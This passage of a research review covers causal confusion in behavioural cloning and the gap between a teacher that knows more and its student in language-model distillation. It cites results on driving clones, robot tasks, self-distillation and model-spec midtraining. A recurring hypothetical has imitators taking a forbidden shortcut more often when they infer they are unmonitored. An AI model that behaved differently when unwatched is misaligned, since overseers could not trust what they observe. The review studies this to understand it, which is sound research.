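De Haan and colleagues used five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained a demonstrator by reinforcement learning, then trained two identical networks on recordings of it. One network also received the demonstrator's previous action, as an extra number in the two control tasks and as a digit in the corner of the screen in the games. The other network received random noise in place of the number in the control tasks and the unchanged screen in the games.

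Both networks predicted held-out recordings almost perfectly, and in Pong the one with the digit predicted them better. When the networks took control, those without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks with it needed many more demonstrations to catch up, or never did.

The same thing can happen without a planted cue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V using overhead images. Only one also received the car's past positions.

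| Policy | Held-out prediction score (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted held-out recordings less accurately drove better on all three measures, although the collision figures have wide error ranges and are weak evidence on their own. An engineer choosing between the two policies by prediction accuracy would therefore have picked the worse driver.

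### Searching for the inputs that matter

With *n* recorded features, the demonstrator might have relied on any of 2ⁿ subsets. De Haan and colleagues train one network to cover all of them. For each training example, they hide a random subset of the features and tell the network which ones are hidden. After training, choosing a subset (a "mask") produces a policy that uses only those features. They look for the best mask in one of two ways.

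The first method, policy execution, needs a total score for each episode but no further help from the demonstrator:

1. Draw a mask at random and let its policy act for one episode.
2. Record the total reward.
3. Use linear regression on all episodes so far to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward.
4. Draw the next mask, favouring features with high estimates, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable mask.

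The second method, expert queries, replaces the reward with the demonstrator's answers:

1. Let policies with random masks act, and collect the situations they reach.
2. Pick out the situations in which the policies disagree most.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of them.
4. Score the masks by how well their policies predict these answers, again using linear regression to estimate the value of each feature.

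In the brake-light example, the second method would probably select a scene with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, because policies that use the light would act differently there from policies that ignore it.

Policy execution and expert queries both found the correct features in MountainCar and Hopper and excluded the previous action. Policy execution took only tens of episodes, while DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, policy execution recovered all of the lost performance in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, but expert queries did not work.

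The search depends on features that each describe one thing. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. When they mixed the three MountainCar features, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

A standard test for identifying the false cue from recordings alone checks whether a feature still helps predict the action once we know the previous situation and action. In MountainCar, the real causes failed this test along with the false cue, because the past almost completely determines the car's present position and speed. Someone therefore has to intervene to identify the false cue.

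In the yard, even these interventions would miss the problem with the banner about camera logs. The search exposes the previous-action cue because the imitator's own actions change it, but those actions don't affect the banner. Suppose each shortcut earns 3 points and each fine deducts 10. Under the usual conditions, a clone that follows the banner loses about 0.2 points per step and one that ignores it loses 1.1, so policy execution would keep the banner. No mask can select the fine itself, because it is not among the recorded features.

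### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a false cue that nobody had deliberately added. The demonstrations came from a program driving in CARLA, a realistic simulator, with access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The clone received a camera image, its own speed and a route command such as "turn left".

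In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, as in the red-light example of the copycat problem. Low speed therefore predicts "no throttle", and the clones learned to stop too often and had trouble setting off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without trying to use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

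Researchers trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of data, and those trained on 10 hours drove best in most conditions. Their explanation is that most additional hours show the same few ordinary situations, so the data's variety grows too slowly to outweigh the false cue.

A partial remedy was to train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to choose an action. This encourages the network to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a free road ahead. Some cars still got stuck, but in an unfamiliar town and weather the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

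A drop in inertia failures can be misleading on its own. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that a car with more throttle gets stuck less often but is more likely to hit other cars, so it adds the two failure rates together.

### Using history without copying it

An imitator sometimes needs the history, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. Wen and colleagues studied this conflict in six simulated robot tasks. The demonstrators had complete information, while the imitators received the robot's joint positions but not its velocities or the forces acting on it. Two successive observations show roughly how fast each joint is moving, but also what the demonstrator just did.

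To measure copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks, its predictions were more accurate for the two-frame clones than for the demonstrators. In Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. Clones that were more predictable relative to their demonstrators tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrators' reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some clones in the HalfCheetah running task never started to move.

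Their remedy uses three networks. An encoder condenses the two frames into a set of features, and a decoder uses the features to choose an action. An adversary tries to work out the previous action from the features, and the encoder learns to stop it from succeeding. But consecutive actions are usually similar, so erasing everything about the previous action would also erase much of what the decoder needs. Wen and colleagues therefore show the adversary the correct next action too. The encoder then tries to maximise

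H(previous action | features, next action)

and has no reason to hide what the two actions have in common. A further penalty discourages it from passing on unnecessary detail. The table gives the average reward per episode.

| Task | Clone, one frame | Clone, two frames | Two frames with adversary | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
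| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |

The second frame helped in five of the six tasks, so a clone can benefit from history and still suffer from copying. The adversary improved performance further in every task, but in Humanoid every imitator was still so far behind the demonstrator that copying is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Better control again coincided with worse prediction. In Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the extra penalty had about ten times the plain clone's prediction error and more than twice its reward. Wen and colleagues also report that their method did not significantly improve performance when the inputs were images.

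For images, *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* proposes a simpler remedy, based on a rough rule for when training produces a policy that copies previous actions. Suppose the demonstrator's action changes unexpectedly in 1% of frames, and a copying policy is wrong only in those frames. If the policy that drives best has an average error of 3% on the recordings, training will select the copying policy instead. Copying is therefore most likely when changes are rare or the scene is hard to interpret.

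The remedy penalizes mistakes more heavily when the action changes. The engineer first trains a small network to predict actions from past actions alone. She then trains the imitator with extra weight on the frames where this network is most wrong, such as when a traffic light turns green. The table shows success rates in CARLA's dense traffic, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Method | With speed | Without speed |
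|---|---|---|
| Clone, single image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Clone, image history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History, adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| History, DAgger with 120,000 queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| History, weighted keyframes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the speed was available, the weighted policy only matched a clone that had no history, probably because speed was the main thing missing from a single image. Without the speed, history became useful and the weighting improved the results considerably. With very large weights, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane, and the weighting may also treat a mislabelled frame as an important change.

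A hidden penalty can produce such misleading frames. When the fine in the yard lasts a whole shift, routes never change within a shift, so the trips that are hardest to predict from past actions are the first trips of the 20 shifts without a fine. If the engineer gave those trips five times the usual weight, the imitator would cross on the first trip of a shift 56% of the time instead of 20%, and would then keep crossing. This weighting makes sense only if something in the image explains each change, and the image doesn't show the fine.

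*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate part of the network to predict the *change* in action from the image history. If the demonstrator braked at 0.5 in the last frame and 0.6 in this one, the target is 0.1, so the network can't get it just by copying the 0.5. The main policy combines the resulting features with the current image, but training the policy doesn't change those features. In CARLA's dense traffic without the speed input, this method completed 52.0 of 100 routes, compared with 34.1 for the plain history clone, 41.9 for the keyframe method and 42.7 for DAgger.

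They also tested for copying by intervening on the history. At moments when the car was moving and the policy would have kept driving, they replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The plain clone switched to stopping in 41% of cases, the keyframe policy in 23% and their own policy in 16%. This is more direct evidence of copying than the success rates, because only the apparent past changed.

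Torne and colleagues found in 2025 that some robot policies with long histories have the opposite fault and use past actions too little. Their method, past-token prediction, trains a policy to predict past actions as well as future ones. Removing information about past actions could make a policy that already uses them too little worse, so an engineer should compare the predictability of the clone's actions with that of the demonstrator's before choosing a remedy.

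### The dispute over the cause

Spencer and colleagues object to the label "causal confusion". They attribute these failures to limited data or a limited model, and say that covariate shift magnifies the errors as they feed into the imitator's later inputs. De Haan and colleagues agree that the shift exposes the error, but they think the error itself lies in which inputs the imitator relies on. The two accounts imply different results for some remedies.

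| Remedy | Expectation if the imitator uses the wrong input | Expectation if data or model are too limited |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations of the same kind | May not help, because the false cue still predicts well | Help if they cover every situation |
| Richer model | May learn the false cue just as easily | Helps if it can represent the demonstrator's policy |
| On-policy data | Help, because the imitator's own actions break the correlation | Help, because the imitator trains on the situations it will reach |

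Evidence is mixed on whether more demonstrations help. The inertia failures increased with more data, contrary to a simple version of the second account. But Spencer and colleagues require data that cover every situation, and Codevilla and colleagues say their extra hours of data added little variety. In some of the tasks with a planted cue, the network caught up when it had enough demonstrations.

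Spencer and colleagues report that cloning works well on standard control benchmarks with large enough networks and thorough training. They also added the previous action to the inputs, as de Haan and colleagues had done. The average score improved slightly in MountainCar, from −107.8 to −105.4. In Walker2d it fell from 5,349 to 4,451, but the results varied so much that the drop may be due to chance. They say that cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments in which it had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, using better optimisation and other types of model.

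On-policy data should help under both accounts, and it usually did in the robot tasks. In CARLA, however, 120,000 answers from the demonstrator raised the history clone's success rate by only about two percentage points, while reweighting the original recordings raised it by ten. Reweighting adds no new situations or labels, so ordinary training must have missed a better policy that the same data could support. The training errors also suggest this, because without the speed input, the weighted policy had a lower unweighted error on the recordings than the plain clone, even though only the plain clone was trained to minimise that error.

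These results at least partly support Spencer and colleagues' explanation of why training goes wrong in driving. The test with the replaced history still shows that the trained clone depends on a false cue. Both can be true, because the explanation concerns how the policy came about and the test examines what it does.

Spencer and colleagues also propose a remedy for cases where the demonstrations reach every situation at least occasionally. Their method, ALICE, runs the imitator in a simulator and weights each recorded situation according to how often the imitator reaches it, without needing new answers from the demonstrator. They prove limits on its errors, but cloning already did so well on the standard benchmarks that there was little room to show an improvement. Reweighting would not solve the yard problem either, because the log contains both routes for the same observation and the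 weights do not indicate which route a fine would call for.

### A correction that turns into a clone

In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, described a shortcut that they say no amount of data removes. They start with a large robot model that works in general but fails at precise tasks, such as pushing a plug into a socket. They leave this base model unchanged and add a small network that learns to correct it. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over, and the small network learns from the difference:

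correction = operator's action − base model's action

Suppose the base model would move the gripper 10 mm and the operator moves it 12 mm, so the right correction is 2 mm. If the small network receives the base model's action as an input, it can learn to output "12 − 10", using the images to work out the 12 and copying the 10 from its input. When the robot adds this correction to the base action, the two tens cancel. Guo and colleagues prove that, with this input and no restriction on the functions the network can learn, finding the best correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The small network then has to learn the whole task from only a few examples, in the situations where the base model failed.

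They withhold the base action from the correction network and give it only the length of the planned movement. In a simulated task of sticking a soft pad onto a target, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the correction network raised the rate to 95.0%, but the rate fell to 40.0% when the network also received the base action. The robot often hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out. In a real plug-and-socket task, two hours of human help raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% over 30 trials. Retraining the large model with the same amount of help gave a success rate of 20.0%.

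The experiment supports leaving out the base action, but the proof establishes little about learning from limited data. It shows that the two learning problems have the same solutions, and with unlimited data from the operator, a clone of the operator would be a good policy wherever the operator had taken over. The same algebra applies without the base action as an input whenever the images and the robot's state determine that action, because an unrestricted network could compute it from them. Leaving it out therefore probably helps by making the shortcut harder for a small network to learn from a few examples. This fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and models, although Guo and colleagues describe the failure as causal confusion.

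### Asking demonstrators for their reasons

Other researchers collect more information from the demonstrator instead of working out the causes from actions. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) use an eye tracker to record where people look while playing Atari games or driving in CARLA. They mark where the person looked in each frame, with fainter marks for glances shortly before and after. During training, they penalise the network if the parts of the image that most activate it differ from these marks, but the finished policy needs no eye tracker.

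Banayeeanzade and colleagues' Atari tests include games that show the previous action on the screen, which human players have no reason to look at. They report that their method's gain over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in CARLA. If the next best method added 10 points, for example, a 179% larger gain would be 27.9 points. The method assumes that the demonstrator does not look at irrelevant objects, though the researchers acknowledge that people get distracted.

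In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) ask demonstrators to communicate their reasons deliberately. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee attaches markers to the cup and the machine and says things like "pick up the cup". The robot uses the markers and speech to learn which parts of its camera image matter, and no longer needs them after training. In their example, a bowl always stood beside the cup during the demonstrations, and robots trained with other methods could learn to reach for a place next to the bowl. Robots trained with CIVIL succeeded more often, especially in new arrangements. People also spent less time in total teaching them, because the robots needed fewer demonstrations.

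Both methods help an imitator select among things it can see. A person who looks for a camera before crossing the yard reveals that the camera matters, and an eye tracker could record that glance. But a robot that read about the fine at the start of its shift has nothing to look at later. If a demonstrator said "I'm going round because of the fine", CIVIL would have no object in the image to highlight. The engineer could still store the sentence with the log and use it to fill in the missing column.

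### Hidden goals instead of hidden penalties

Most of these experiments introduce or reveal a false cue while the demonstrator's goal stays the same. The demonstrators usually had physical information that the imitators lacked, such as the velocities of the robot's joints or the exact positions of other cars. This information often leaves traces in a sequence of images, so an imitator that uses its history well can recover some of it. It is also clear what the imitator should do with that information, because the demonstrator's goal never changes. An unseen incentive such as a fine may leave no trace, and even an engineer who knows about it still has to decide whether the imitator should respond to it.

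Swamy and colleagues, and later Shao and colleagues, ran the experiments closest to a hidden penalty. They hid a simulated robot's target speed from the imitators. The target determined which behaviour earned a reward, so the imitators could not see part of the demonstrator's incentive. But in Swamy and colleagues' HalfCheetah task, the learner could see at every step whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A robot that goes round the yard gets no comparable signal, because it pays nothing whether or not the fine applies.

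## Experiments with teachers that know more than their students

Language-model researchers often create an imitation gap on purpose. They give a teacher model an answer, a prompt or a clearer image, and train a student that lacks this material to match the teacher's output. They hope the student will gain the material's benefit without needing to see it.

### From removing a prompt to one model in two roles

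*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) used a long prompt of sample conversations to make a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model was then trained to give the same probabilities without the prompt as with it, a method the paper called context distillation. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the method to instructions and working notes that change from task to task. The teacher reads the instructions, reasons step by step and answers, while the student learns to produce the final answer from the question alone.

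If only the teacher sees a prompt, but that prompt never changes, the student can still match the teacher because it has nothing to average over. The same is true of a penalty that applied in every recorded episode. When the material that only the teacher sees differs between examples, the student has to average over it.

On-policy self-distillation uses different material for every problem, usually a worked solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review from August 2026, describe the procedure for mathematics:

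1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. A frozen copy of the same model reads the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but at each position in the attempt it gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. The engineer measures the forward KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities at each position and averages it over the attempt.
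4. She updates the student to reduce this average and moves on to new problems.

The teacher is no more capable than the student, only better informed, so the engineer doesn't need a larger model.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, address a different practical problem. Companies often let customers see what their best models do but not how they reason, so an engineer has no reasoning to copy. The researchers collected successful runs of a large model on multi-step tasks, such as planning a trip, and used the actions in those runs as hints for a smaller model. Their main method, π-Distill, trains one network in two roles:

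1. As the teacher, the network reads the task and the hint, then attempts the task.
2. The teacher's update maximises E[reward] − β KL(teacher ‖ student). The second term discourages solutions that the student would find implausible.
3. The student's update makes the teacher's high-reward attempts more probable when the hint is missing from the input, with the same charge for distance.
4. A weight α sets the balance between the two updates.

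The two roles share all their parameters, so the student can improve even when only the teacher's update is applied. Penaloza and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation with a task reward added, where the student makes the attempts and maximises E[reward] − β KL(student ‖ teacher). The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B on new trip-planning tasks and on simulated customer service for a shop.

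| Training | Trip planning | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Reward only | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Copying the large model's full reasoning, then reward | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| On-policy self-distillation with reward | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, three settings of α | 40.7–44.1% | 29.7–31.1% |

The hints clearly helped compared with the "reward only" row, which uses the same reward without them. The table doesn't isolate the reward's contribution, because both methods always include it. The benefit of π-Distill generally shrank when a hint moved the teacher further from the student at the start. In some runs, the teacher instead learned to ignore the hint and became nearly identical to the student early in training. Performance in those runs fell below that of training on the reward alone.

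### What the answer does to the student

In September 2026, Hossain and colleagues measured how much a reference solution helps the teacher. They cut off a student's attempts at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had failed, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, the rates were 99% and 95%. Failed attempts included those that ran out of space as well as wrong ones, and 62% of the training attempts ran out of space, so the solution often helped the model finish rather than correct an error.

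The teacher can therefore help most on failed attempts, which made up about 70% of the training material. Over 100 training steps, the average entropy of the student's next-token probabilities rose from 0.40 to 0.70. The student's most probable token matched the teacher's at 93.2% of positions early in training and 88.8% late. The student's accuracy on three sets of competition problems still rose from 37.1% to 40.2%.

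Hossain and colleagues link the growing uncertainty to averaging, since a mixture of several confident teachers is less confident than its members. But results from their alternative method, OASIS, suggest that averaging is at most part of the explanation. OASIS trains only on attempts that reached the right answer, where the solution gives the teacher almost no advantage. Entropy still rose, from 0.25 to 0.49 in the 1.7B model and from 0.28 to 0.67 in the 4B model. Ordinary self-distillation raised it from 0.35 to 0.69 in the 4B model. Another possible cause is a cap on how much any single token can add to the loss. If the teacher strongly favours a token, that token's contribution exceeds the cap and no longer raises its score in the student, while the remaining terms still lower it. At the usual setting, the cap affected about three in ten positions.

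The benefit of self-distillation seemed to disappear as models got larger, with gains of 3.05 points at 1.7B, 1.98 at 4B and 0.14 at 8B. However, Hossain and colleagues also list an 8B run that used four times as many training problems and scored about two points above the untrained model. OASIS improved on the untrained model by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes but generated about 16 times as much text.

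Robert and Qader's review reports much worse results for some models, with relative losses of up to 17%. The figure comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, July 2026). They studied thinking models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and gave the teacher a full worked solution. The table shows average accuracy on the same three competitions.

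| Thinking model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

In a separate test on number puzzles, the method slightly improved two models without long reasoning, from 55.3% to 55.9% and from 48.8% to 49.4%. Giving the teacher only the final answer harmed the thinking models less than giving it the full solution. To check whether the extra information was responsible, Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher. Accuracy rose to 39.2% when that teacher was not given the solution and fell to 35.0% when it was.

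The losses appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, and at 32,000 or more they matched their old scores or fell below them. Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the solution has no reason to hesitate, so it discourages words such as "wait" and "maybe" that often begin a correction. In one attempt that went on to reach the right answer, the informed teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. After training on the larger teacher with the solution, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, compared with 3.9 before. Training on a teacher without the solution left the rate almost unchanged. The researchers say these results don't prove that the drop in hesitation caused the drop in accuracy.

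Self-distillation improved Qwen3-1.7B in one study and damaged it in the other, and the model's thinking mode probably explains much of the difference. Hossain and colleagues switched this mode off for the attempts the model trained on, while Kaur and colleagues left it on. When Kaur and colleagues tried both settings with Qwen3-4B, accuracy stayed at 59.0% with the mode off and fell to 53.2% with it on. The studies also used different loss functions and attempts of different lengths.

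Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it and harmful if not, and they rank the bare final answer as the riskiest kind. The results for thinking models don't fit that ranking, since the full solution did more harm than the final answer alone. A comparison with a larger teacher supports the ranking better. Students scored 59.5% when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0% when it had nothing extra and 71.3% when it had step-by-step hints. Robert and Qader acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking, and they warn that one of these competitions has just thirty questions, so a single question changes a one-attempt score by more than three points.

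### Why students of informed teachers stop looking

An informed teacher can also discourage a student from finding the information itself. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) studied this with models that answer questions about small details in large images. The teacher receives an enlarged crop of the relevant area, and the student receives the whole image. In the training examples, that area typically takes up 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. The student could get the same view with its zoom tool.

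At its first token, the student either opens a zoom call or starts to answer. The teacher already sees the enlarged crop and would gain nothing by zooming, so it favours answering, and the student learns to do the same. Training the student on its own attempts doesn't help, because the teacher still sees the crop when it judges them. Giving some of the teacher's labels more weight doesn't help either, because none of them demonstrates a search. The student easily learns the teacher's confidence, which is the same for every image, but it learns only an average of the teacher's answers, because their content depends on details the student can't make out.

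The original model zoomed on every question, while four students that other groups had trained on informed teachers zoomed on 7%, 23%, 50% and 59% of questions. The students also agreed with false statements about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. When zooming was optional, they were 2 to 7 points less accurate than when they had no zoom tool, while the original model was 9.5 points more accurate. Their developers had wanted them to answer without zooming, and training worked in that respect. One of the students, Vision-OPD, averaged 76.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for the original model.

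LEAP adds a training signal for each decision the teacher never makes. It rewards the student for zooming in on the area that the teacher's crop came from. It also has the student answer some questions without zooming, and trains it to zoom more readily on those it gets wrong. The student still learns its answers from the teacher's probabilities. The resulting student zoomed on 87% of questions and averaged 82.2%, though it still accepted false statements 10 percentage points more often than the original model. Both new signals were necessary, as the student zoomed on 33% of questions with one of them alone and 2% with the other alone.

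Rewarding correct answers instead of well-chosen crops worked badly. The student found the right area on 43% of questions, compared with 75% with no reward for the choice of area. It could still see the whole image, so it could often answer correctly after zooming in on the wrong place.

The same problem could arise in the yard. Suppose the operator posts the day's rule on a noticeboard, and a robot loses 1 point per shift for the time it takes to read it. The first robot gets the rule by radio, so it never visits the board. A second robot without a radio would benefit from reading it. In the 20% of shifts without a fine, it could save 3 points on each of ten trips. That averages 6 points per shift, or 5 after subtracting the point lost to reading. But no record shows a robot at the noticeboard, and the first robot would never give "read the board" as a DAgger label.

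### Restricting the teacher or its influence

One remedy is to prevent the teacher from using anything the student can't recover. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this for simulated agents. It trains two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's, to produce matching descriptions of the same moment and different descriptions of different moments. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning, but its policy receives only these descriptions. The student then runs the same policy with its own encoder.

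The aim is for the teacher's observation to add no information about the teacher's action once the student's observation is known. Mammadov and colleagues therefore prevent the teacher's reward from influencing the encoders, which would otherwise learn to pass on private information. In one of their grid worlds, an ordinary teacher sees every neighbouring cell and never needs to turn, while the student sees only the three cells in front. A teacher restricted to the shared information has to turn to look around, so its demonstrations include the search that an ordinary teacher leaves out. The researchers report that RAIL did better than both standard imitation and reinforcement learning directly from the student's observations.

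In the yard, a RAIL teacher would still be fined but would not know when the fine applied. Crossing saves 3 points and loses 8 in fines on average, so this teacher would go round on every trip, and so would its student. The engineer would get the always-penalised policy, but only because the fine is large and common enough. If it applied in fewer than 30% of shifts, the teacher would cross on every trip. The result also changes if both robots can see their score after each trip. The teacher would then demonstrate breaking the rule, crossing once at the start of a shift to find out whether the fine applies. This loses a net 5 points on average but gains 5.4 over the other nine trips.

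RAIL requires the engineer to train a new teacher, so it can't repair an existing log. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, restricts the teacher more mildly by combining the probabilities of a teacher that has half the solution with those of a teacher that has all of it:

log q = (1 − λ) log q(half) + λ log q(full) − constant

With λ below 1, the student follows a target that depends less on the end of the solution. This reduced what Zhang calls shortcut events by 21.7% and raised average scores by 2.3 points compared with using the full solution. In one example of the problem, a student trained on the fully informed teacher cited a "reference solution" in its answer, though it had never been given one.

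Other researchers leave the teacher alone and change how much the student learns from it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, use a stronger teacher and separate two reasons why it might disagree with the student. They give the same hint to both models, then measure the remaining gap at each token:

gap = |log P(token | teacher with hint) − log P(token | student with hint)|

A large gap suggests that the teacher is more capable, because both models now have the same information. DOPD trains the student strongly on the teacher at such tokens. A small gap suggests that the hint explained the original disagreement, so DOPD applies a weaker training signal there. Yu and colleagues tested the measure by leaving tokens out of ordinary distillation. Without the 20% of tokens with the largest gaps, language models improved only about half as much as usual after 100 steps, and models that also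 process images improved about a fifth as much. Leaving out a random 20%, or the 20% with the smallest gaps, made little difference. The full method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 7.5 points for language models and 6.0 for image-processing models.

If both robots choose the same route once they know about the hidden fine, this test would show that their disagreement came from missing information. DOPD would then train the second robot only lightly on its choice of route, which would reduce the pull towards the average but would not determine which route it should take.

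### Adding rewards and correcting the student's own mistakes

A task reward gives the student a reason to depart from the teacher when copying does badly. In the example of the doors, where an informed demonstrator never enters the code, a reward could lead the imitator to try the code and keep using it. With a hidden penalty, the result depends on whether the reward includes that penalty. Take the yard where the demonstrators use the shortcut at 5% of monitored steps and 90% of unmonitored ones, and apply the on-policy objective of Penaloza and colleagues with β = 1. If the student can't tell when it is monitored, its best shortcut rate is:

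- 12.8% with no task reward
- 75% with 3 points for each shortcut and no fine
- 0.1% with the 3 points and a 10-point fine in monitored episodes.

An engineer who rewards only speed would therefore undo most of the caution that the student learned from its teacher.

The last remedy is DAgger. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that fix software bugs over many turns. A stronger teacher labels every turn as usual, but either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns falls towards zero during training. The resulting 4B and 8B agents fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set taken from real software, beating the best alternative training method by 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points. The teacher's early help matters because a weak student acting alone often fails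 before it reaches any situation worth learning from.

Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* describes a simpler version. The student starts fixing a bug, the expert takes over partway through and finishes, and the student trains only on the expert's turns in runs that fixed the bug. Adding these runs to ordinary demonstrations produced better agents than demonstrations alone. Training on the student's own successful runs often made the student worse, because a run can pass every test and still contain bad habits such as reading the same files repeatedly.

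In both studies, the teacher had the same history as the student, so the gains come from correcting drift, not from supplying missing information. Mixing in turns from an informed teacher would bring back some of the self-delusion that on-policy training removes. Suppose a teacher who knows about the monitoring takes half of the turns in the yard, and the student can't tell who acted. Seeing a shortcut at the first step would still multiply the student's odds of "unmonitored" by about 4, compared with 18 if the teacher always acts and 1 if it never does. This effect fades as Li and colleagues reduce the teacher's share, but it would persist in Lauffer's version, where each of the expert's turns follows its own earlier turns, which reveal what it knows.

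### A missing solution and a missing penalty

The averaging and the missing demonstrations of search should carry over to hidden incentives. Other results depend on the reference solution following from the problem, so a student that is better at math needs it less. The share of failed attempts that the student could rescue on its own rose from 37% at 1.7B parameters to 50% at 4B. By contrast, a larger network would not help a robot work out whether it is monitored if nothing it observes depends on the monitoring.

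Giving the teacher the solution also leaves its goal unchanged. Teacher and student are both trying to reach the right answer, so the engineer can check which attempts succeed and train only on those, as OASIS does. A fine changes what the demonstrator wants to do, and checking for success would not separate the two routes through the yard, because both reach the building. If the engineer kept only the steps that incurred no fine, she would remove the monitored shortcuts but keep all the unmonitored ones, and the clone's shortcut rate would fall only from 22% to 18.8%.

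The assistant prompt that Askell and colleagues removed is closer to a penalty, because it changed how the model behaved more than what it could do. But that prompt was the same in every example. An engineer could test the harder case by announcing a fine in only some of the teacher's prompts, then training the student without any of those prompts. If the teacher behaved like the demonstrators in the yard, the student should again take the shortcut 5% of the time when every teacher prompt announced a fine, and 22% of the time when a random 80% of them did.

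## Fine-tuning experiments that change the reasons behind the same behaviour

Robots that avoid a shortcut because they fear a fine and robots that avoid it because they dislike it can leave identical logs, and an imitator trained only on routes cannot tell them apart. A language model may have more evidence about the reason, because its training can include text about why someone would act that way. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. When the examples are transcripts to copy, fine-tuning is behavioural cloning with words as actions. Several groups have kept the transcripts the same, or nearly so, and varied the reason that accompanies them.

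### Identical cheese preferences, different values

A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on synthetic documents that discuss a spec, after training on general text but before training on demonstrations. They argue that demonstrations alone don't determine how the model should behave in new situations, and that the documents can.

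In the simplest test, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B trained on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that attribute these preferences to a fondness for affordable things, and the other on documents that attribute them to a fondness for American culture. After the cheese conversations, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Copies that had trained only on the documents showed these tendencies more weakly, so the conversations strengthened each copy's value even though neither value appears in them.

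An engineer whose log contains only monitored trips could try the same thing. She could write documents explaining that robots go round the yard because people walk there, then train a language-model agent on the trips. The documents would supply the reason she wants the agent to act on, even if the demonstrators had a different one.

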